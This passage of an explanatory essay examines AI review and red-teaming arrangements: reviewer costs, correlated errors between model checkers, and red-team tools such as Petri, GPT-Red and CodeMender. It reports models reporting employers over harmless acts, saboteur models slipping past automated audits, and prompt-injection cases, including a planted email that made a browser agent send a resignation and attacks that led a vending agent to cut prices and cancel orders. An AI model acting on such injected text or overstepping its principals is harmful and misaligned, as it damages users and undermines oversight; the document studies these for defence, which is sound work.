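The maker's ability to repair rejected work matters less for limiting damage than it does in mathematics. A competition problem needs a right answer, but the payment team can leave the old account numbers in place. If a rejection stops the script from running, it prevents the harm even when the maker doesn't know how to fix it. That protection lasts only as long as the script stays blocked, so it is lost if the maker submits a second wrong version and the reviewer passes it.

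### Twelve arrangements for software design

*LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement* (Kanamarlapudi and K, June 2026) compared 12 ways of organising agents that design software. Each arrangement designed eight systems, from a link shortener to an order-processing system, five times. That makes 480 runs, although the paper reports 520. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the designs, and three language models scored them from 1 to 5.

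| Arrangement | Score | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer demands rewrites, five rounds | 4.637 | $0.43 |
| Reviewer from another model family | 4.606 | $0.27 |
| Panel of three specialist reviewers | 4.552 | $0.18 |
| Single attempt, no review | 4.514 | $0.08 |
| Reviewer using the same model | 4.493 | $0.42 |
| Reviewer accepts or rejects the design | 4.431 | $0.20 |
| Debate before a judge | 4.353 | $0.15 |
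| Three designs merged into one, without a rubric | 3.752 | $0.34 |

Review by the same model was no better than a single attempt and cost five times as much. Review by a model from another family scored significantly higher than same-model review, probably because the two families miss different errors.

The accept-or-reject reviewer was adversarial in tone, but designs made with it scored lower than those from a single attempt. After a rejection, the maker added paragraphs about security or error handling without changing the design. The best-scoring arrangement also used a hostile reviewer, but there the maker was prompted to discard and redo each rejected section, and to treat a rejection as evidence that the whole approach was wrong. In three quarters of these runs, the reviewer still hadn't accepted the design after five rounds. The harness used the designs anyway, and they scored well.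 If the reviewer's acceptance had been required, most runs would have produced nothing.

The differences are small. The best arrangement beat a single attempt by 0.12 points on a five-point scale, and no human scored any of the designs. Kanamarlapudi and K write that all three scorers ranked the rewrite arrangement first, but in their own figures only one did, and the other two scored review by another model family higher. The rewrite arrangement also had more rounds than most of the others. The safest result to rely on seems to be that an ordinary review by a second copy of the same model added cost without measurably improving quality.

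### When objections remove what the task needs

A reviewer told to attack a document can usually find something to cut. *TriAdReview* (Zhou, Dai and Ling, 2026) tested a system in which one reviewer played devil's advocate on the engineering and another looked for ways the proposed design could crash or lose data. When the maker refused a suggestion, another model ruled on the dispute. Compared with the maker working alone, scores over two rounds changed as follows.

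| Task | Change in score, % |
|---|---|
| Security audit | +27.6 |
| Code generation | +20.8 |
| Architecture design | +15.6 |
| Reviewing a proposal | −0.8 |
| Requirements analysis | −7.5 |

A requirements analysis has to list everything a system must do. The reviewer proposed cutting parts that the task needed, such as a module for analysing customers' mood in real time, and the completeness score fell from 4.4 to 2.8 out of 10. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the prompt so that the reviewer looked for missing requirements, which reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. In the other tasks, the maker tended to include too much, so cutting improved the result.

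The gains are less certain than they appear in the table. The main scorer, which was the same model as the maker, found an overall improvement of 10.1 per cent. A second scorer, which was also one of the two reviewers, found an improvement of only 2.7 per cent, which was not significant. The system cost seven times as much as the maker alone.

The rule for settling disputes also had a flaw. Zhou and colleagues intended that no model should rule on a dispute it was part of, but under the rota they list, the maker's model ruled whenever the maker refused a suggestion from the second reviewer. Across all disputes, the rulings upheld the maker's refusal 58 per cent of the time.

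A reviewer looking for unnecessary complexity in the payment team's work may mistake a safeguard for clutter. For example, it might object to a script that first copies the old account numbers to a backup, because the script would be shorter without that step. A reviewer that judges only correctness may also fail to restore an ethical constraint that the team dropped earlier.

### Splitting the judge

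Somebody still has to decide which objections are serious, and model judges can be too lenient. Wahi describes a judge that gave 4 out of 5 to a program containing live passwords and code that silently discarded every error. The judge praised the error handling as defensive. It had detected the fault but counted it as a strength, so telling it to look harder would not have helped.

Four rounds of rewriting this judge's instructions did not improve its agreement with reference scores. Making it write its reasons before the score then raised exact agreement from 42.6 to 51.9 per cent. Most of the reference scores came from another model that Wahi had adjusted to match human reviewers, so these figures only partly measure agreement with people.

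In September 2026, Wahi proposed dividing the judge's work among four roles:

- The examiner lists facts about the work, such as where it discards errors, and may not comment on quality.
- The advocate argues for the highest score that those facts support.
- The critic, which Wahi calls the challenger, argues for the lowest. If it establishes certain faults, fixed limits apply. For instance, a confirmed critical leak of memory or another resource caps the score for robustness at 2 out of 5.
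- The judge, or adjudicator, checks the critic's claims against the list, then writes its reasons and finally the scores.

The caps are the most promising part, because a persuasive advocate can't argue them away once the fault is confirmed. But a model still has to confirm the fault, and all four roles depend on the examiner's list. If the examiner leaves out the discarded errors, the other roles have no record of them to argue from. Wahi has not tested the design and warns that the argument could produce the same lenient verdict with better reasoning behind it.

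### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose makers submit 100 changes, of which 20 are faulty. A reviewer catches 70 per cent of the faulty ones and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the sound ones.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Accepted | 6 | 72 | 78 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The share of faulty work among accepted changes falls from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent (6 in 78). More than a third of the rejections are mistakes, and each of those takes up somebody's time.

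*DATUM* (2026), which concerns the checking of models' reasoning about maps, adds up the cost of a verifier from three parts: running it, having a person look at what it rejects or can't decide, and the losses from errors it lets through. The same accounting gives a condition for review, if it also allows for failed repairs and for sound work that the maker breaks. Let

- *p* be the share of changes that are faulty,
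- *c* the share of faulty changes that the reviewer catches,
- *f* the share of sound changes that it wrongly rejects,
- *r* the share of caught faults that never take effect,
- *d* the share of wrongly rejected sound changes that the maker then breaks,
- *L* the loss from one fault that takes effect,
- *k* the cost of one review, and
- *H* the cost of handling one rejection.

Review is worth its cost when

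*L* × [*pcr* − (1 − *p*)*fd*] > *k* + *H* × [*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The bracketed term on the left is the number of faults that review removes per change, minus the number it introduces. If this is zero or negative, review does harm no matter how little it costs. The right-hand side is the cost of reviewing one change and dealing with the rejections.

Suppose a review costs $0.50 and handling a rejection costs $20. For the 100 changes, the total is $50 + 22 × $20 = $490. If every rejection blocks the change until a person has resolved it correctly, then *r* = 1 and *d* = 0. Review prevents 14 faults, so it pays when a fault would cost more than $35. Now suppose the maker reworks the rejected changes without supervision, repairs half of the 14 faults and breaks a quarter of the eight sound changes. Review then removes a net five faults, so at the same handling cost it pays only when a fault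 would cost more than $98.

The result also depends heavily on how common faults are. If only one change in 100 is faulty, the same reviewer makes about 14 wrong rejections for every fault it catches. Even with perfect handling, each fault must then cost more than about $374 for the review to save money. *HALLMARK* (2026) similarly found that models that check citations were useful mainly where faults were common or a person filtered the warnings.

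Real reviewers vary widely around these invented rates. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models rejected correct programs because of invented requirements, overly strict assumptions about inputs, or style. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models and found that part of the problem came from wrong labels, since many programs labelled correct had real defects. With corrected labels, the models wrongly rejected 3.7 per cent of sound programs when they gave only a verdict, and 5.9 per cent when they also had to explain the fault and propose a fix. They accepted about 1 per cent of the faulty programs.

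Those were short programs, most with a planted bug, which are much easier to review than a long manuscript or a change to a large system. The proposed fixes for faulty programs passed the tests in 93 per cent of cases. But 29 per cent of the fixes to programs that still counted as sound after Farrag's later checks failed or would not run, which is a reason not to apply a reviewer's edits automatically.

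The payment script easily meets the condition for most faults, because a bad run could misdirect 300 payments and a review costs little. But *c* must be the catch rate for the particular fault. If the reviewer checks the thief's account number against the same forged letter the maker used, *c* is close to zero and even a large *L* doesn't make the review worthwhile.

The third premise therefore holds for some faults and some arrangements. Reviewers catch errors that makers miss, but adding one reviewer often left the result unchanged, and more elaborate arrangements gained a few percentage points at several times the cost. The premise is most secure when a rejection blocks the action, the reviewer and critic have to cite evidence, and a person handles disputes. In the supplier example, the harness must refuse to run a rejected script, and the reviewer must be able to check the account number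 against a source other than the letter.

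## Whether the checker's errors are independent

A second reviewer adds protection only by catching faults that the first one misses. If both miss the same faults, the second review adds expense but no protection.

### What independence means

Two reviewers' errors are independent if the second is equally likely to miss a fault whether or not the first missed it. This applies the standard statistical definition of independence, which Knight and Leveson (1986) used in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

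Keeping reviewers apart doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. Developers can give them different instructions, use separate contexts so that one can't read the other's reasoning, or choose models trained by different companies. Any of these may make the errors less alike, but two models from different companies can still misread an ambiguous request in the same way, partly because they learned from overlapping collections of text.

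Suppose each reviewer misses a share *p* of the faults, and a fault takes effect only if both miss it. Let *M*₁ be 1 when the first reviewer misses a given fault and 0 when it catches it, and define *M*₂ in the same way for the second. The chance that both miss is the average of *M*₁ × *M*₂. That equals the product of the two averages, *p*², plus the covariance of *M*₁ and *M*₂. The correlation *r* is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, each of which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The covariance is therefore *rp*(1 − *p*), and

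chance that both miss = *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*)

In the earlier example, 20 of 100 changes were faulty and a reviewer caught 70 per cent of them, so *p* = 0.3.

| Correlation *r* | Chance that both miss a fault | Faulty changes that slip past both | Chance that the second misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 1.8 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.195 | 3.9 | 65% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 6.0 | 100% |

One reviewer working alone would also let six through, so at *r* = 1 the second adds nothing.

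*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a general formula for the share of faults that two reviewers both miss. If their miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share is *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). It cannot exceed the smaller miss rate, but the two miss rates alone don't determine it. With miss rates of 10 and 5 per cent, both reviewers miss 0.5 per cent of faults if their errors are independent, but they could both miss as many as 5 per cent if their errors are correlated.

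Errors can be correlated even when neither reviewer influences the other, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose both reviewers always catch the same 10 of the 20 faults, and each misses each of the other 10 with a probability of 0.6, independently of the other reviewer. Each still misses 30 per cent overall, but on average both miss 3.6 faults, instead of the 1.8 expected if their errors were uncorrelated, which gives an *r* of about 0.43. Using a different model for one reviewer helps here only if it tends to miss different faults.

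Errors that the reviewer shares with the maker raise *p*, not *r*. The reviewer sees only the faults this maker has made, so if it misreads the same requests, it will miss more of them than it would of faults in general. A developer should measure *p* on the maker's real mistakes, because a test with planted faults could make the reviewer look better than it is.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority output counts as correct. The predicted gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently.

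To test whether separately written programs fail independently, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and then ran on a million more. Of the 27 versions, 23 were correct on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as if they had failed independently at the same rates. Eight versions failed together on two of the tests.

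Students at both universities made the same mistakes. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer once the computer rounds the numbers. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had originally concluded only that independence failed for this program, and that the result might not extend to others.

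Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of those 48 then failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. Different agents made this mistake in different programming languages.

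Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one very bad program caused more than half of individual failures, and any two sound programs could outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times. Voting can remove a mistake made by only one agent but not one shared by two of the three.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of making the programs differ. Twelve models, mostly small or fairly old, wrote solutions to 224 problems under three kinds of prompt, one of which asked for an unconventional approach. Changing the prompt made almost no difference to which tests the programs failed, while changing the model helped somewhat. Voting among three programs achieved 43 per cent of the gain that independent failures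 would have allowed, and 27 per cent when one model had written all three. The programs failed together even more often on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, where a developer most needs a second opinion.

### How similar language models' errors are

Reviewing a program is a different task from writing one, so the errors that writers share may not fully carry over to reviewers. Several groups have also measured how often models agree on wrong answers and wrong judgements.

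Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Models agreed on errors more often if they came from the same company. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, so a developer who picks the two best models may be picking two that make similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also reported that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that model judges are biased towards models similar to themselves.

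The 60 per cent figure is not the *r* in the formula, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured *r* directly for nine judges from seven model families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average between pairs was 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that *k* correlated judges are worth is

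effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For the nine judges this gives about 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member 71.8 per cent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9 per cent of cases. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer, but people disagree about many of these sentences, so the panel may do better on questions with clearer answers.

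If *r* were 0.39 in the payment example, the second reviewer would catch 2.6 of the six faulty changes that the first missed, leaving about 3.4 undetected. An independent reviewer would catch 4.2. The second reviewer would still help, but much less than the developer might expect.

Newer models give similar figures. In Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, the average correlation among 15 models on a mixture of tasks was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On a harder exam, they were 0.40 and 0.38. Chen also found that correlations between pairs understate how often a whole group fails. All 67 models in a larger pool were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 per cent), while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, and an incorrect answer key would also make every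 model look wrong.

Gorbett and colleagues examined how much using models from different families reduces the errors that two models share. They had 15 models judge true and false claims, and trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered *r* from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another type of classifier that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families than for pairs from the same family.

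The formula shows why this gain is so small. At *p* = 0.3, lowering *r* from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the number of faults that both reviewers miss from 3.3 to 2.9. Keeping *r* at 0.36 and lowering both miss rates to 0.25 reduces the number to 2.6. Making both reviewers slightly better can therefore catch more faults than making them differ more from each other.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give both models two statements of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same statement with "larger". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The method misses shared errors when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are then as consistent as correct answers would be. On three sets of harder claims, the method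 exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors in the models' ordinary answers, after a correction for their tendency to say yes. A company could use it by asking both reviewers whether a script changes only the listed suppliers and, separately, whether it changes any others.

### Models judging their own work

Using the maker's model as the reviewer might cause a further problem if models prefer their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. This comparison can't distinguish a preference for a model's own text from a preference for model-written text in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text in the comparisons it analysed. If all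 models share a preference for model-written text, using a different model as the reviewer won't remove it.

Many reports of self-preference are probably exaggerated. A strong model may prefer its own answer because the answer is right, and an unsure judge may choose its own answer without any bias towards it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known experiments with controls and attributed an average of 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. When *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared answers of equal quality, eight of 20 judges favoured their own, nine favoured the other model's and three showed no clear bias. Some self-preference remains after controls. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), it persisted on programming tasks even when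 the texts were about equally predictable to the judge.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) looked only at wrong answers to questions about medical images, and hid from each verifier which model had written them. Every verifier was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than another model's, even after adjusting for how lenient it was and how easily other verifiers accepted each model's errors. This could happen without favouritism, because whatever led a model to produce a line of reasoning may also lead it to accept that reasoning when checking it.

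But a reviewer from another family isn't automatically better. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which used advanced mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble catching Gemini's errors. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker verifier, failed to identify errors in the stronger models' solutions. Using a weak model from another family as the reviewer, instead of the maker's own model, could lower *r* and still let more faults through.

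### Assigned and real dissent

An adversarial reviewer objects because it has been prompted to. Committees have used the same device by having one member play devil's advocate. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared playing devil's advocate with real disagreement.

*how to make the best decisions* (2018), an extract from her book in Spirituality & Health, describes one experiment. Each participant considered a compensation case and saw arguments that the experimenters had prepared but presented as other people's. Two of these people agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. In some groups a third argued for high compensation, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both versions, so any difference in the participants' thinking had to come from whether they believed the dissenter meant it.

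Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison a devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for their original view. Their own experiment varied whether the group knew the advocate's real opinion and whether that opinion matched the assigned one. People proposed more and better solutions with a sincere dissenter than with any of the three versions of the devil's advocate.

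It is unclear how far this applies to agents, since an objection's sincerity may not affect how a maker responds. The parallel is closest for an advisory reviewer, which has to persuade the maker. The experiments also suggest a limit to what a prompt can do. Telling a model to disagree changes its stance but gives it no new evidence, and a reviewer with the same evidence and blind spots as the maker may object to something harmless and overlook the real fault.

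### Making the checks differ

The easiest remedy is to use a checker from another model family, and the evidence supports a modest benefit. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), for example, a strong reviewer from another developer found 58 per cent of factual errors, while the maker's own model in a new session found 48 per cent. However, more of the other developer's reviewer's complaints about code were wrong.

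Withholding the maker's explanation and other reviewers' verdicts prevents a different kind of shared error, in which the reviewer adopts their reasoning. The reviewer should still get the original request and letters, because a reviewer that reads only the planner's summary inherits any mistake in it. Errors passed on this way make agents agree even when their models are quite different. However, withholding information can't help when the same model misreads the same letter twice.

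The third remedy is a check that works by a different method from the maker's, so that what misleads the maker is less likely to mislead the check. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) describes a system of this kind for proofs in statistics papers. The system uses Lean, a program in which people write mathematics as code. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks every step of a proof mechanically, so persuasive wording cannot get a false step past it.

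KAPPA handles each result in a paper in several stages:

1. A drafting agent translates the statement into Lean and lists the steps of the paper's proof.
2. A separate reviewing agent, called the gate, compares the translation with the paper. If it passes, the software records a fingerprint of the statement, so that nobody can change it later without detection.
3. A proving agent tries to prove each step by the paper's own route. If the paper doesn't justify a step, the agent records a gap and continues with the rest.
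4. An auditing agent recompiles the proof, compares the fingerprints and runs a script that lists every assumption the proof depends on.
5. If a step looks wrong, another agent investigates, preferably by proving a counterexample in Lean, and a second agent must confirm the finding before the system reports it.

In a demonstration, a short note stated that *x*² ≥ *x* for every real number because *x* and *x* − 1 always have the same sign. The proving agent couldn't justify that step, and another agent refuted the statement in Lean with *x* = ½. Anyone can rerun a Lean proof like this without a language model. For two of the problems that KAPPA reported in its tests, the only evidence was an argument that agents had reviewed, so there was no proof file to rerun.

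She and Wang tested the system on three published papers with known errors, without giving it access to the corrections. In all three, it found the error at the step named in the published correction. It also found further problems that She and Wang confirmed by hand. The same model using Lean directly did worse on the longest paper, and reported some results as proved when it had proved only narrower versions.

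The weak point is the translation into Lean, because Lean can confirm a valid proof of the wrong statement. One test paper claimed that a single constant works for every sample size. A careless translation could let the constant change with the size, which would be much easier to prove. Only the gate and later reviewers can catch that mistake before the final report, and they are Claude models like the drafter, although the reviewers use a stronger one. KAPPA therefore prints the Lean statements beside their places in the paper so that a person can compare them. Errors that writers and reviewers share can still go unnoticed in the translation, but a person has much less to inspect there than in the whole proof.

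Few tasks have a check as strict as a proof checker, but a different source of evidence can serve a similar purpose. If all the reviewers rely on the forged letter, *r* is close to 1 for the thief's account number, even if their models come from different companies. A phone call to the supplier, using a number already on file before the letter arrived, would fail only if something else also went wrong.

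All of these measurements concern honest mistakes, and agents might also cooperate against a check.

The fourth premise is only partly true when two language models read the same material. The second model catches some of the first one's errors, but considerably fewer than an independent reviewer would. Changing the prompt or using another company's model closes only a little of that gap. The premise is much more likely to hold when the second check uses a different method or different evidence. In the supplier example, the company would therefore do better to spend its money on the phone call than on a third reviewer.

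## Red-team agents: testing a design by attacking it

To find out whether its limits and reviewers would stop a forged letter, the company in the supplier example could forge one and feed it to a copy of the system. A red-team agent automates this kind of test. It acts on a system to try to make it fail, so that people can fix the weaknesses it finds before anyone exploits them.

A red-team agent has to produce a failure that other people can reproduce, whereas a reviewer gives an opinion that somebody then has to check. For example, a reviewer might write that the executor may accept the same approval twice, but a red-team agent would have to get a second script to run on a used approval. One of the defects that Jing found only by testing was of this kind.

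Tests of this kind can check the first four premises before the company uses the system. To see whether the work is divided, the tester lets the red-team agent write everything the executor would write, and checks whether an account number changes without the other agents' involvement. To see whether the limits hold, the tester has the red-team agent plant misleading text in a letter. A deliberately wrong script tests whether the reviewer's objection has any effect. The system fails this test if the script still runs, whatever the reviewer wrote.

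To check independence, the tester can give the planner and the reviewer the same 100 forged letters separately and count how many mislead both. If each is misled by 20 letters, independent errors would overlap on about four. If 15 letters mislead both, the reviewer protects the company much less than its own score suggests. Attacks alone can't test the fifth premise, which requires comparing the system with a single agent on ordinary work.

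### The loop

1. The tester describes the system, what must not happen and what the attacker controls. In the supplier example, no account number may change unless the supplier asked for it, and the attacker can write letters but can't touch the database.
2. The red-team agent proposes an attack.
3. The harness runs the attack in a safe copy, with invented suppliers and no connection to the bank.
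4. A judge decides whether the forbidden outcome occurred. Here a program can compare the database before and after.
5. Somebody repairs the weakness.
6. The harness repeats the old attacks, in case the repair didn't work or undid an earlier one. It also repeats some ordinary jobs, to make sure the system still does its work.

The copy has to be close enough to the real system that a failure in the copy suggests the real system would fail too. The systems described below differ a good deal in how closely their copies match.

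### Attacks on paper

People can also attack a design before anyone has built it. In threat modelling, they go through a plan or diagram and list what an attacker could do at each point. This takes little work and can cover events too dangerous to stage. But nobody has run the resulting scenarios, so they are closer to an adversarial review than to a reproducible failure.

*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested part of this work by using eight models in 52 configurations to sort threats into the categories of STRIDE, a standard checklist that includes impersonation, tampering and leaks. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not well enough for reliable threat modelling. Sorting threats is also a narrower task than finding them. The experiment did not measure whether an agent's attack on a design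 makes the finished system safer, so it is weak evidence either way. The most cautious way to use such an attack is as a list of things to try on the running system.

### Petri: an auditor, a target and a judge

Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for testing models, in October 2025. It mostly looks for bad behaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving users or resisting shutdown, and less for weaknesses an outsider could exploit.

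In Petri, a researcher writes a seed instruction, a plain description of a situation to test. An agent called the auditor then invents the details, plays the users and makes up the results of any tools the target model uses. It can also roll the conversation back and try another approach. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript on several scales and picks out the worst cases for people to read. Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. In some runs, models tried to report their employers for acts that the scenario described as harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

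The main difficulty is that a model may notice the test and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and has the auditor rewrite any that are implausible. Researchers also rewrote the seeds. Together the two changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3 per cent. But the more realistic scenarios hid the opportunities for misbehaviour among ordinary material, and some models missed them. A better score could therefore mean that a model declined to misbehave or that it didn't notice the opportunity.

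The second version used 181 seeds, two auditor models and three judges, which makes 362 conversations and 1,086 scores for each target. Using several judges reduces the influence of any one judge's biases, but the scores aren't independent, since three judges scored each conversation and probably share some errors.

Later work made the simulated audits more realistic. In one experiment, Anthropic showed a model an audit and a real transcript side by side and measured how often it picked the audit as the genuine conversation. An audit indistinguishable from real use would score 50 per cent. Audits in which the auditor invented everything scored 4.6 per cent, and using real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the score to 32.8 per cent. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that runs the target inside a real coding product, with its actual instructions and tools, in a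 sandbox. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders will regard the results as neutral.

An automated auditor can miss a lot. When Anthropic tested its audit process on a group of models that included three saboteurs, the automated agent exposed only one on its own. A person reading some of the transcripts found the evidence against the other two.

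### OpenAI's trained attacker

Petri's auditor is an ordinary model with a prompt, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the first public version, which attacks the company's browser agent. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns the browser agent's predicted reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again.

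In one case the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the browser agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all users. The company gave no success rates and wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

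*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) reports results for a stronger attacker of the same name, trained alongside a varied group of defending models. In each round, the attacker gets a goal and one place it may edit, such as a single search result. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. Automatic checks reject any attack that alters something a real attacker couldn't reach. The defender earns its reward for resisting the attack and for finishing its original task, because it could learn to refuse everything if only resistance were rewarded.

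OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares the attacking model of the same name with human attackers on scenarios from an earlier public competition. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for the humans. Some of that gap comes from GPT-Red being able to practise on the target. GPT-5.5, which was not specially trained to attack, roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and did much better when it could test its drafts. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

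GPT-Red also attacked an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, practising on a simulation before attacking the live agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The simulation was evidently close enough to the live system for the attacks to carry over. The lowest price the system allowed was $0.50, so the attack did damage while staying within the limit, much as the thief's account number would in the supplier example.

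Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of their attacker against nine fixed models, then found that attacks that worked on one model did not always work on the other eight. A planted sentence that misleads the planner may therefore not mislead a reviewer running on a different model. However, an attacker who can practise on both models could search for a sentence that misleads both.

### CodeMender: attack and repair

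Google's CodeMender attacks ordinary software instead of a model and, unlike Petri, also writes repairs. According to *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026), the agent first scans a program for flaws, then writes code that exploits a suspected flaw and runs it in a sandbox. If the exploit works, the agent writes and tests a patch, and a model checks that the program's other functions still work. A developer must approve the patch before it is applied.

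A reviewer's list of suspected flaws leaves developers to sort the real ones from the false alarms, whereas a red-team agent produces a working exploit that anyone can rerun. But an exploit shows only that something is wrong, and finding the cause can take more work. In one example from *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025), the crash report pointed to a memory overflow, but the actual mistake was in how the program tracked nested elements in a file. A failed exploit also doesn't prove the code is safe, because the agent may have written a bad exploit.

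Popa and Flynn reported that open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines, accepted 72 security fixes from CodeMender over six months. Human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. The count doesn't show how many flaws CodeMender missed or how many of its patches the researchers rejected. According to Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*, the program that executes commands on the user's machine has an optional sandbox, so anyone copying the design also has reason to check where the exploits run.

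### When the judge miscounts

A program can easily check whether an account number changed, but judging an attack meant to make a model write something harmful is much harder. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-team harness that reported a large number of successes. Most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase, because the scorer had checked only for that phrase.

Let *π* be the share of attempts that really succeed, *η* the share of real successes that the judge flags, and *φ* the share of failed attempts that it flags by mistake. Then

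share of flagged attempts that are real = *πη* ÷ (*πη* + (1 − *π*)*φ*)

*Agentic Security* gives roughly *η* = 0.9 and *φ* = 0.3 for typical pattern-matching scorers. If 50 of 1,000 attempts really succeed, such a scorer flags 45 of them, along with 285 of the 950 failures. The tester would report a success rate of 33 per cent instead of the true 5 per cent, and only 45 of the 330 flagged attempts (14 per cent) would be real successes.

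Repeated attempts make this worse, because testers often count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of them. If a judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of failures, independently each time, 100 failed attempts will produce at least one false alarm 87 per cent of the time. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack method with the best reported score ranked last after a correction for false alarms.

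Changing the judge can also reverse which model looks weaker. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a set of attacks that, according to a rule-based judge, succeeded 24 per cent of the time against Claude Haiku and 40 per cent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge put the rates at 64 per cent for Haiku and 36 per cent for Sonnet.

A trained attacker may learn to exploit the judge. In one of Wallace and colleagues' examples, the target had instructions not to output special symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the judge, a grading program, counted as a violation. The fault was in the judge, so a developer who tried to fix the model in response would be wasting effort.

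*Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation* (Shouqi, Nazly and colleagues, August 2026), a small academic study, has a similar weakness. In it, an interrogator pressured a target playing a healthcare assistant, a customer support agent or a financial adviser, and a judge scored each conversation from 0 to 1. Scores fell by 0.17 to 0.20 when the interrogator used several kinds of pressure instead of one. The targets rarely broke their ethical rules in the first three exchanges but did so much more often after the sixth, so a short test would have missed most of the violations.

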